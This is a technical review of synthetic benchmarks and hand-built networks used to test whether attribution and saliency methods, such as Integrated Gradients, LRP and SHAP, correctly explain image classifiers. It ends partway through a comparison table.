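Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, built a dataset of images made from handwritten digits. Each image has four quadrants, each the size of one digit, and three channels, like the red, green and blue layers of a photograph. For each image, a program picks the left or right side with equal probability, then draws any digit for channel 1, an even digit for channel 2 and an odd digit for channel 3. The channel 1 digit appears in all four quadrants, while the other two appear only in the two quadrants on the chosen side. The label is the even digit if that side is right and the odd digit if it is left.

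```
Side: right     Label: 2

Channel 1     Channel 2     Channel 3
 8   8         .   2         .   5
 8   8         .   2         .   5
```

With the same digits on the left, the label would be 5. The 8s in channel 1 are pure distractors.

A network that used only channel 1 would get 10 per cent accuracy. One that used only the side would get 20 per cent, because the side determines whether the label is even or odd and so leaves five candidates. One that used both digits but not the side would get 50 per cent. An ordinary convolutional network reached 93.7 per cent on the 1,200 test images, so it must have used both the digits and the side.

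The layout also sets the score that an explanation has to beat. Of the twelve quadrants across the three channels, eight contain a digit and two contain the deciding digit. A map that spreads its attribution evenly over all twelve quadrants puts a sixth of it in the right two. The fairer baseline is a map that highlights every digit stroke equally, which puts about a quarter of its attribution there.

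The mask is hard to draw because the label also depends on the side. A network can recognise a 2 on the right of channel 2 and ignore channel 3. Another network might infer the side from the position of the 5, or from the empty half of channel 2. Both could be perfectly accurate, but a mask around the 2s matches only the features the first network uses.

Narayanan and Bergen used the images to test a prototype network, which compares patches of the input with stored patches from training images and adds up the similarities using learned weights. It reached 97.8 per cent accuracy when it stored separate patches for each channel, and 68.5 per cent when each patch covered all three. For the image above, the three patches that contributed most all showed a 2 in channel 2. The network keeps the channels separate until the final sum, so its weights are direct evidence about the model ground truth.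 Most of the weights for channel 1 were close to zero, so the digit there could hardly affect the answer.

For two of the ten classes, the patch that most often ranked first was unexpected. For the label 5 it was blank, which is reasonable because an empty right half indicates an odd label. For the label 8 it showed a 2, and Narayanan and Bergen suggest that the network treated the two shapes as similar. The network still classified at least 95 per cent of the 8s correctly. The patch showing a 2 is wrong by the ground truth in the data, but it may accurately describe the comparison the network makes.

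### Picking out one object among several

Arras and colleagues used questions about rendered scenes so that the relevant object could change while the image stayed the same. In a typical photo dataset, one large object sits in the middle of each picture. Each of their 10,000 images shows three to ten geometric objects on a grey surface, with random positions, colours, sizes and materials. The images come with 39,761 simple questions. One might be "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", in which case the mask covers that sphere. If the objects are equally large, a map that marks all of them evenly puts between a tenth and a third of its attribution on the target.

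The model, called a Relation Network, answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. Arras and colleagues compared ten explanation methods on these correct answers. The best was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn. In the version that did best here, a neuron i in most layers receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [(zᵢwᵢⱼ)⁺ / Σₖ(zₖwₖⱼ)⁺] · Rⱼ

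where z is a neuron's activation, w is the weight of a connection, the plus sign sets negative values to zero, and a small bias term is left out. For example, if three neurons contribute 3, 1 and −2 to a neuron with relevance 1, they receive 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Excitation Backprop applies this rule in every layer, while the best version of LRP used a different one at the input.

The table gives the mean share of attribution that fell on the target object.

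| Method | All correct answers | Model almost certain | Large target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals at each layer, scored 0.58. Grad-CAM and Deconvnet, an older method related to Guided Backprop, did worst by a wide margin. The top three methods put more than 90 per cent of their attribution on objects, so when they missed the target, they mostly marked another object instead of the background.

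Arras and colleagues used the masks to tune each method's settings and its conversion to positive values. The settings made a large difference. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average colour of the training images as its baseline, but only 0.27 with the usual black one. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended.

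The benchmark establishes the data ground truth for simple questions, but the 100,000 complex questions, which involve counting, comparison and spatial relations, have no single correct mask. For a question about the objects that are the same size as a small brown sphere, the narrowest mask contains only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest adds every object that any step of the question selected. LRP still outperformed Integrated Gradients on the narrower masks.

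It is less certain that the masks also match the model ground truth. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, since a model can read an object's colour only from the object itself. On these questions alone, the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, so Arras and colleagues concluded that the model mainly uses the target whatever the question. This is reassuring but partly circular, because the check relies on the maps under test. A method that always marked the object named in the question would also pass. Redrawing the scenes without the other objects would have been a more direct check.

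### When the deciding feature moves

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, changed the images to check what their model relied on. Each image in their dataset, BlockMNIST, stacks two blocks. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a square pattern of lines that is the same in every class. The digit is on top half the time. Networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking the pattern left almost every answer unchanged. We therefore know both which block determines the label and which block the networks use, though not which parts of that block.

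The gradients of ordinary networks still highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues call this *feature leakage*, because the map for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. To test the idea, they built a version in which the digit is always on top. The gradients then highlighted the digit and mostly ignored the pattern.

A small example shows why leakage happens. Suppose an image has five positions, one of which contains the label as −1 or 1 while the others contain 0. The model

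f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

is always right, and its gradient is 1 at every position, including the four empty ones. This model is linear, so it couldn't have a different gradient for each image. But Shah and colleagues proved a similar result for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer. If the signal can appear in any of the first half of the blocks, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally strong on all of those blocks and zero on the rest. Real networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

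Whether leakage is an error depends on how the image is changed. Blanking the pattern does not change the answer, so the pattern contributes nothing to it. The gradient, however, measures how the output would respond to slight changes in those pixels, perhaps towards a digit. The version with the digit always on top supports this reading. Networks trained on it got only about 55 per cent right when the digit was at the bottom, so they had learned almost nothing about digits there, and their gradients there were weak. Shah and colleagues accept that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but object that people will wrongly take a highlighted pattern to mean that the pattern mattered.

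Leakage disappeared in networks that had been adversarially trained, meaning trained on images altered to fool them. These networks were just as accurate, but their gradients highlighted only the digit. The main evidence, though, is a set of example maps, which show the contrast clearly but don't measure its size.

BlockMNIST also supports a less certain result on photographs. Shah and colleagues retrained one network on only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on only those with the smallest. On two photo datasets, CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the first network did worse when less than about 40 per cent of the pixels were kept. But a retrained network may learn different features from the original, so this result alone can't show whether the gradients described the original correctly.

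### Rules that combine several objects

Except in the complex questions, every deciding feature so far occupies a single region or object. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF to test what happens when the model has to combine several. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels containing up to three randomly placed white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They tested seven label rules, including these four.

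| Rule | Label |
|---|---|
| Simple, box | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple, letter | 0 for A, 1 for B |
| Both boxes | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Conditional | With the large box: 1 if the small box is also present, otherwise 0. Without the large box: 0 for A, 1 for B |

The other three rules are also conditional, with the objects in different roles.

Kim and colleagues measured the network's accuracy separately on each of the twelve possible combinations of objects. It was close to 100 per cent for most of them and never below 90. This is much stronger evidence than a single overall accuracy, because many of the combinations differ by only one object. If the network is right on both members of such a pair, adding the object changes its answer exactly when the rule requires it. The benchmark therefore establishes the model ground truth for whole objects,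 although the network might still use only part of an object, such as a corner of a box.

A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its attribution fell on the relevant objects. With the simple rules, most methods passed this test on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop did not. Even the better methods assigned some attribution to irrelevant objects when these were present. Only one version of DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input, succeeded on every combination under both simple rules.

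The other five rules were much harder. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely passed on average, and the rest did worse. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination under any of these rules. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object whichever rule the network had learned, so a user couldn't have told from its maps which rule that was.

One of the worst cases occurred under the conditional rule in the table, for images with the large box and a B but no small box. The large box makes the label 0 with or without the letter, so the mask contains only the box. Thirteen of the fifteen methods had their lowest score on this combination, and most of them put more attribution on the letter than on the box.

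The mask is slightly unfair to some of these methods, as we can see by calculating the Shapley values. Let the output be the probability of label 1, and let u be the output for an empty image. The output is 1 with only the B, 0 with only the box, and 0 with both. Averaging over the two orders in which the objects can appear gives

letter: ½[(1 − u) + (0 − 0)] = (1 − u)/2

box: ½[(0 − u) + (0 − 1)] = −(1 + u)/2

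If we ignore the signs, the box's share of the total is (1 + u)/2. The rule does not define a label for an empty image, so u could be anything from 0 to 1, and the box's correct share could be anything from half to all of the total. An exact Shapley map might therefore put half of its attribution on the letter and fail the test. But it would never put more on the letter than on the box, so methods that did so were wrong even by this more generous standard.

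If an image is labeled 0 because it has no large box, there are no pixels for an explanation to mark. Kim and colleagues sensibly leave such images out of the score, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can convey that something is missing.

### What the background changes

A black background makes the task easy for both the network and the explanation methods. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with photographs of baseball stadiums, keeping the objects and label rules the same, the methods' worst scores fell well below one half, even under the simple rules.

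Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, varied the background more systematically. Each image contains one or both of two shapes made of four square blocks, a T and an L, mixed into a background:

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

The background is independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, or a greyscale photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing correlates neighbouring pixels, which turns pixels outside the shape into suppressors.

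There are four tasks. In the linear task, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other. The second task uses the same shapes but multiplies them into the background instead of adding them. In the third, the shape's position and rotation vary. In the fourth, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither shape alone predicts the class, so the network has to combine them.

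Clark and colleagues compared sixteen explanation methods with four maps that ignore the model: random values, the image itself, and two standard edge filters, Sobel and Laplace. The methods usually did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. On smoothed noise, the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them in both the moving-shape task and the two-shape task.

The edge filter succeeds partly because of how the images are designed. Smoothed noise has no sharp edges, so the shape's outline is the sharpest thing in the image, and the filter can find it without any information about the network. The comparison is still fair, because an explanation that loses to an edge filter gives the user nothing they couldn't get from the image alone. However, the result does not show that edge filters would do well on cluttered photographs.

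Clark and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop on smoothed noise to suppressors, but the strength of the shape, α, also changed. They chose α separately for each background so that the networks would reach at least 80 per cent accuracy. In the task with the moving shape, α was 0.575 on independent noise and 0.375 on smoothed noise, and in the multiplicative task it was 0.64 and 0.04. Only the task with two shapes used the same α on both backgrounds, so it offers the cleanest comparison.

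How well the methods compare with the baselines also depends on the score. According to the abstract of the 2024 journal version of *XAI-TRIS*, popular methods often fail to do significantly better than random maps and edge filters. This matches the results on the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to be moved to match the true shape. Clark and colleagues divide this distance by the longest distance in the image and subtract the result from 1. On a 64 by 64 image whose true shape is a small spot in the centre, a flat map then scores about 0.73, which leaves little room for a method to score above chance. On their other score, the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall on the shape, most methods beat the baselines for most combinations of task and network.

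XAI-TRIS establishes which pixels are informative about the label in the data, but it assumes that the network uses the whole shape. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that a network could use only some of the shape's pixels. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, the mask covers the positions of both the T and the L in every image, because a missing T is as informative as a visible L. This mask therefore accounts for informative absences better than one covering only the visible shape would.

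Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used the busiest backgrounds, crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. They placed filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on these scenes, with random colour, size, rotation and position. All six classes share the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test scenes do not appear in training. Four networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy, so they must have relied on the shapes.

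Domeniconi and colleagues wanted to test class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. These maps usually come from the last convolutional layer, where a 224 by 224 pixel image has shrunk to a grid of about 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. If a 16 by 16 pixel shape fits inside one cell, even a map that highlights only that cell has a precision of just 25 per cent. They therefore took the maps from an early layer, which has finer detail but more noise.

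The masks served mainly to evaluate other scores, which researchers use on photographs that have no masks. Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures how far the model's confidence falls, agreed least with the masks. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, a map with 0.5 at almost every pixel got a good Average Drop score, comparable to those of real methods. Such a map only darkens the picture, and the network still recognises it. ROAD was a better score. It compares the effect of removing the most important pixels first with that of removing the least important first. A combined score that Domeniconi and colleagues built from ROAD and two other measures agreed best with the masks, although it only tied with ROAD on FunnyBirds.

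This ranking depends on what counts as agreement with a mask. Domeniconi and colleagues used cosine similarity, which for a map of zeros and ones equals the overlap divided by √(map area × mask area). For a filled square of 20 by 20 pixels, a map marking only its 76 border pixels scores 0.44, while a blob that covers the square and an equally large area around it scores 0.71. If the network recognises squares by their borders, the faithful map gets the lower score. The background visible inside an empty square is also what distinguishes it from a filled one, so Domeniconi and colleagues go too far in stating that including background in a map is definitely an error.

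### Planting a cause in photographs

Results on artificial shapes may not carry over to real pictures. One way to test this is to add a feature to photographs, such as a watermark on every image of one class. But the photographs still contain their original features, so a network can be accurate without using the watermark.

Zhou and colleagues solve this by first damaging the original labels. In a dataset with two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. A network that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most

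p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5, each new label is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the image shows, so the original content doesn't help predict it. The images are then modified to match their new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every positive image. Any network with an expected accuracy above p* must use the watermark. The probability of guessing 95 per cent of 200 test images correctly by luck is far below one in a trillion.

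This establishes what an accurate network must use, as well as what determines the label in the data. A network with 95 per cent accuracy might have solved the earlier tasks in several ways, but here the planted change is the only source of information about the label. The true region must also include every place where a change could have occurred, because the network can recognise a negative image by its missing watermark. Zhou and colleagues call this the joint effective region. An accurate network must use information from this region, but the experiment does not identify which pixels within it the network uses.

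They applied the procedure to photographs of easily confused bird species, using five kinds of change: blurring, brightness, hue, pixel noise and a watermark. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall in the joint effective region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. When the region covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69 per cent of its attribution there, compared with the 40 per cent expected if attribution were spread evenly over the image.

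The methods generally found a watermark more easily when it was present than when it was absent. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, although people most need help with the ones they can't see. Zhou and colleagues followed the networks during training, when rising accuracy means growing reliance on the planted change. Attribution to the change rose consistently with accuracy only for SHAP on watermarks.

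They then raised r, so that the original content became useful again. With r above 0.5, the network can use either source and there is no single correct split, but the Shapley value sets a limit. Let a(·) be the accuracy with only certain features available, M the planted change and O the original content. For a perfect network, a(M) and a(M and O) are both 1, a(neither) is 0.5 and a(O) is at most r. The planted change's share of the credit is then

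½[a(M) − a(neither) + a(M and O) − a(O)] / 0.5 ≥ 1.5 − r

The planted change must get all the credit at r = 0.5 and at least half at r = 1. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other changes, and most other methods did not clearly follow it. This is weaker evidence than the result at r = 0.5, because the formula divides up the network's accuracy over a dataset, which need not match how a map divides up the network's output for one image.

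An earlier benchmark, BAM, does not change the labels. Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images for each pairing, or 100,000 in total. Every image has an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train an object classifier and a scene classifier. According to the survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), BAM's scores compare either two models on the same image or one model on different images. For example, a dog should get more attribution from the object classifier than from the scene classifier.

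Yang and Kim can also control how informative an object is. If a dog appears in every bamboo forest and nowhere else, it identifies that scene perfectly. If it appears in all ten kinds of scene, it doesn't help tell them apart, so a scene classifier has no reason to use it. Zhou and colleagues correctly object that in the first case a network could ignore the dog and recognise the bamboo forest from the forest itself. Their objection has much less force in the second case, where the expected answer is that the dog does not matter, since relying on it would not help.

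BAM therefore provides known ground truth for the data and a prediction about how importance should differ between models. The prediction still assumes that each classifier learned its task from the features one would expect. Relabelling avoids that assumption but makes the problem less natural, because the network has to ignore the birds entirely.

### Why the rankings disagree

Several methods appear in more than one of these experiments, and their results do not always agree. The CLEVR-XAI column gives Arras and colleagues' results for simple questions, and the other two columns give the average results for SMERF.

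| Method | CLEVR-XAI | SMERF, simple rules | SMERF, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | above 0.5 | barely above 0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | above 0.5 | barely above 0.5 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | weak | weak |
| Grad-CAM | one of the two worst | above 0.5 | large drop |

Guided Backprop looks better on CLEVR-XAI partly because of how Arras and colleagues processed the maps. The conversions that gave the best scores squared the attribution values, whereas Kim and colleagues used the raw values. Squaring concentrates a map on its strongest points. If a target's attribution values are twice those of an equally large distractor, the target has 67 per cent of their combined attribution before squaring and 80 per cent after.

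Grad-CAM's poor results are more likely due to the network's structure than to squaring. The Relation Network extracts its feature maps from the image alone and brings in the question afterwards. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, so it cannot easily highlight one of two similar objects over the other, even when the question is about only one of them. SMERF's networks have no separate question, and their feature maps can already separate a box from a letter. Squaring may also have put Grad-CAM at a disadvantage, because its maps are already positive and were not squared, but Grad-CAM was also among the worst on a score that depends only on the ranking of pixels, which squaring does not change.

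The background explains much of the difference between Integrated Gradients' results on SMERF and CLEVR-XAI. SMERF's images have black backgrounds, which the method cannot mark when it uses a black baseline. The scenes in CLEVR-XAI are grey, and the same baseline gave a score of only 0.27.

The plain gradient has the most conflicting results. It did poorly on BlockMNIST and SMERF, but Shah and colleagues report that in Yang and Kim's BAM tests, several more elaborate methods were more likely than the gradient to mark irrelevant features. BAM's comparisons may favour the gradient because they measure how attribution changes between models or images. Noise that is equally strong in both cancels out, but it counts fully against a map scored by the share of attribution inside a mask. Adversarial training improves the gradient's results on BlockMNIST and SMERF. Kim and colleagues confirmed this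 improvement for simple rules but still found a drop when the rules combined several objects.

Image size can also reverse the conclusion about a method. LIME failed to produce sensible maps in nearly all of the XAI-TRIS tasks at 64 by 64 pixels, but it did better when Clark and colleagues ran the same kinds of task at 8 by 8 pixels.

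## Experiments in which the model's own reasoning is known

Most of these rankings assume that an accurate network uses the region inside the mask. *AttributionLab* includes a small experiment in which this assumption fails. The training set has two images, one per class. One shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle at the top left edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The designed mask covers both objects in each image because both differ between the classes. A network trained on these images classified them perfectly. It still classified both correctly when it saw only the edge objects, but it got only one right when it saw only the central objects, which is no better than guessing.

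A map that marks only the edge object is faithful to this network, but it loses points for missing half of the mask. Two images are an extreme case, because the network needs to learn only one difference between them. The general problem is the *Rashomon effect*, which Leo Breiman described in 2001. Many models of the same kind can be equally accurate while using different information.

Careful design reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Domeniconi and colleagues could be sure that their networks used the shapes, but they assumed that the networks used the entire masked region. A network might instead recognise a square by its corners alone. Researchers can find out what a network uses by intervening on it after training and measuring the effect, or they can set the weights by hand so that they know the computation in advance.

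### Removing parts from a trained network

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth took the first approach in *FunnyBirds*, using rendered cartoon birds. Each bird has a neutral body and five parts, chosen from 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 6 pairs of wings, 4 pairs of feet and 9 tails. They randomly selected 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations as classes. They then rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects.

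A program draws the birds, so it can redraw any bird without its beak. The beak's importance is how much the network's score for the correct class then falls. Birds without beaks would normally be absent from the training data, so Hesse and colleagues also trained the network on birds with missing parts. If the remaining parts fit several classes, the training target divides the probability equally among those classes.

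To score a map, they add up its attribution within each part and compute the rank correlation ρ between these sums and the measured falls:

score = ½ + ½ρ

If the measured order of importance is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, and a map swaps the beak and the tail, then ρ is 0.6 and the score is 0.8. Maps unrelated to the measurements would score 0.5 on average.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method, and all were weak on this score. The methods tended to find the important areas but did not reliably rank the parts. The order of the methods also changed from one network to another. The best overall result came from BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the evidence. An attribution map can describe this kind of computation well, so the result may reflect the network's simplicity more than the explanation's quality.

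### When one part can replace another

Removing parts one at a time assumes that the network processes each part separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. In a two-digit image with two 1s, single removals miss both causes if the model answers 1 whenever *either* digit is a 1. The table compares this model with one that requires *both* digits to be 1s, using the same image.

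| Model | Fall without left digit | Fall without right digit | Fall without both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Both (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The Shapley values assign credit to the digits in the OR model, but they are the same for the AND model, so they can't be used to tell which rule the model follows. A test that removes every combination of parts would reveal both the rule and the redundancy. With five bird parts, this test takes only 32 images per bird, but the number doubles with each additional part.

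The birds contain a lot of this redundancy. With only 50 classes among 2,592 combinations, four parts are usually enough to identify a bird. If we draw the classes at random, the chance that another class differs from a given bird only in the tail is about 14 per cent, and for the eyes it is under 4 per cent. When no other class matches the remaining parts, the training target for the bird with the missing part is still the original class, with full probability. A network that met its targets exactly would therefore give the same probabilities with or without the part. Its raw score for the class can still fall. Hesse and colleagues rank parts by the size of that fall, but the ranking may reflect small differences in confidence about an answer that doesn't change.

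Another of their scores avoids this problem. They work out which sets of parts are sufficient to identify each class, then check how well the explanation covers at least one of these sets, using only images that the network classifies correctly. This assumes that the network uses at least one sufficient set, which is a much weaker assumption than that it uses all five parts.

### Silhouettes, time series and tables

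In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the bird experiment to other kinds of data. They turned each bird into a white silhouette on a black background. Some classes had differed only in colour and became identical, so they kept 47 classes. To remove a part, they set its pixels to black. This makes sense for a tail that sticks out from the body, but blackening an eye inside the outline of the head creates a hole where no eye was visible. The eye's measured importance may therefore come from the hole.

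The comparison covers six methods, including two not described earlier in this report, RISE and KernelSHAP. RISE covers random parts of the image many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that keep the output high. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model to the outputs for a sample of altered inputs. The AUC in the table is based on true and false positives, so an uninformative map scores 0.5.

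| Method | SIM | AUC | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 | 1.905 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 | 1.895 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | 1.903 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 | 1.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 | 1.551 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 1.217 |

LIME does worst on SIM and best on the other two scores. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into patches, which separates the bird from the background. The two methods' maps therefore mark the bird but distribute the attribution wrongly among its parts.

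A small example shows how this reverses the ranking. Suppose 5 of an image's 100 pixels show a bird's beak, which has 80 per cent of the true importance, and 15 show its wings, which have the other 20 per cent. A map that covers the whole bird evenly has an AUC of 1, because every bird pixel ranks above the background. But it gives the beak only a quarter of the attribution, so its SIM is 0.45. A map that marks only four of the beak's pixels has a higher SIM, 0.64, but an AUC of only 0.6, because the other 16 bird pixels are tied with the background. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the low AUC of the gradient methods on a bias towards the centre, but maps that mark only a few pixels would produce it too.

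The SIM scores of the gradient methods also vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.43 around a mean of 0.38. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary this much only if many maps score close to 0 and others close to 1. KernelSHAP's result may be partly due to its settings, since it used 25 altered images for each explanation while LIME used 1,500.

For the time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues traced the outline of each silhouette and recorded the distance from its centre to each point, giving up to 1,251 values. They removed parts from the image, traced the outline again and kept the original centre. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63. They note that this doesn't invalidate the measured importance, which depends on how the classifier behaves, even when it is wrong. A more serious problem is that removing a bird's wings changes the length of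 its outline. The values after the gap move to new positions, so the measured importance of the wings includes the effect of that shift. RISE did best, with a SIM of 0.522. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, probably in part because it treated every time point as a separate feature.

The results for tables look much better, but the best one is close to guaranteed. The classifier learned the three-input sine rule described earlier, with each input on a scale of steps of 0.01. The reference importance of an input is the change in the classifier's output when the input falls by one step:

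gⱼ = f(x) − f(x with xⱼ lowered by 0.01) ≈ 0.01 · ∂f/∂xⱼ

This is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by a constant, and the constant does not affect SIM. The plain gradient scored 0.980, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.642 and LIME 0.560.

We can see the effect by applying the methods to the sine sum itself, at the point (0.9, 0.5, 0.2).

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | SIM with reference |
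|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: one step down | 22% | 47% | 31% | 1 |
| Gradient | 21% | 47% | 32% | 0.99 |
| Integrated Gradients from 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 0.52 |

Integrated Gradients correctly measures the effect of reducing the inputs to zero, but the reference uses a different change. If we defined importance as the effect of setting an input to zero, Integrated Gradients would score 1 here and the gradient would score 0.51. The experiment therefore confirms that the gradient describes the effect of small changes well, but it doesn't show which method is better in general.

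### Building the network by hand

*AttributionLab* constructs the network rather than measuring it. The task is to name the most common colour in an image. Each image has a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20) and four patches of different colours. Background pixels randomly replace about half of each patch, leaving a speckled pattern.

The network first detects each colour. Its building block is ReLU, the standard operation that sets negative values to zero. For whole numbers, the following expression is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise:

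above i = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

Subtracting "above 5" from "above 4" gives a detector for the number 5.

| x | Above 4 | Above 5 | Is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To detect an orange pixel with the values (255, 127, 0), the network adds the outputs of three such detectors, one for each value, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three match. A pixel with the values (255, 127, 1) gives 2 − 2 = 0.

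Convolutional layers then count the pixels of each colour. In the simplest version, a layer adds up blocks of 3 by 3 pixels, and further layers add up the sums. To look more like a trained network, another version uses uneven weights that still give every pixel a total weight of 1. A softmax then converts the four counts into probabilities.

Every pixel of the winning colour raises that colour's probability, and every pixel of another colour lowers it. The reference map therefore gives the winning pixels +1, the other coloured pixels −1 and the background 0. This map follows from the network's own weights, unlike a mask drawn from the labelling rule.

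The signs are right, but the sizes are equal only for the counts. If an image has only two colours and the winning colour leads by two pixels, its probability is 0.88. Removing one of its pixels lowers this to 0.73, while removing a pixel of the other colour raises it to 0.95. If the winning colour leads by 50 pixels, removing any single pixel barely changes the probability. Several of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, explained the probability instead of the count, so some of their disagreement with the reference may come from this choice.

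A method passes the test if its F1 score is at least 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | Passes if we ignore the signs, fails on positive or negative pixels alone |
| LIME | Passes or fails depending on how it divides the image into patches |
| Integrated Gradients, Occlusion | Pass with the true background as the baseline, fail with black |
| Grad-CAM | Passes on positive pixels, against a blurred reference |

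DeepSHAP found the coloured pixels but often failed to distinguish evidence for the answer from evidence against it. For LIME, one method of dividing the image failed, another passed at the 0.5 level but would have failed at 0.6, and a third passed at both.

The baseline result is the most useful in practice. Integrated Gradients is certain to give zero attribution only to pixels that equal the baseline, so with a black baseline it can give attribution to the dark grey background, even though the two colours look almost the same to a person. Arras and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their grey scenes, but they could not be sure what the network used. Here the cause is clear because the network ignores the background by construction. With a trained network on photographs, however, nobody knows the right baseline.

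### Deletion tests and unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often evaluate attribution maps without a reference map by checking how the model's output responds to changes in the marked pixels. A *deletion test* removes pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution and records how quickly the output falls. An *insertion test* adds them to an empty image in the same order and records how quickly the output rises. Sensitivity-N changes random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with each set's total attribution.

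All three tests can fail if the altered image is unlike the training data. To study this, *AttributionLab* adds channels to the network that activate for any colour other than the background and the four target colours. These channels connect to the counter with random weights, so replacing a pixel with black, as these tests commonly do, changes the counts unpredictably. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ordering of eight explanation methods and the ordering based on the known answer.

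| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Disturbed by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Eight methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The second network's individual rankings, listed in the appendix, also give different values: about −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. The exact size of the effect is therefore doubtful, but both sets of figures show poor agreement. Even the network that ignores unfamiliar colours reached only 0.42 on insertion, so unfamiliar inputs are not the only problem.

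The tests did much better on a simpler network, which counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when that count is divided by 30. Because the background really is black, a deleted pixel looks like any other background pixel. *AttributionLab* adapted the tests to change one pixel at a time and reports correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the known answer.

One way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the network. A *remove-and-retrain* test deletes the highest-ranked pixels from every image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls. The gaps are familiar to the new network because it was trained on them, but it may also learn to use features that the original network did not. Suppose the original network reads only the left digit of the two-digit images, and a faithful map marks that digit. If we delete it from every image,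 the retrained network can use the right digit and still reach 90 per cent accuracy. The small drop makes the faithful map look poor.

Liu and colleagues generate artificial data from known distributions, so they can calculate exactly which values a removed feature could take given the remaining ones. Replacing the feature with such values keeps the input realistic, but the new values still contain information from correlated features, so this approach doesn't isolate the removed feature.

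A hand-built network also shows that an attribution map can score well on deletion and insertion tests while being almost entirely wrong. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) compared fourteen methods, including RISE and Integrated Gradients, on an image classifier whose weights they had set themselves.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Cosine similarity to the known answer |
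|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| RISE | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

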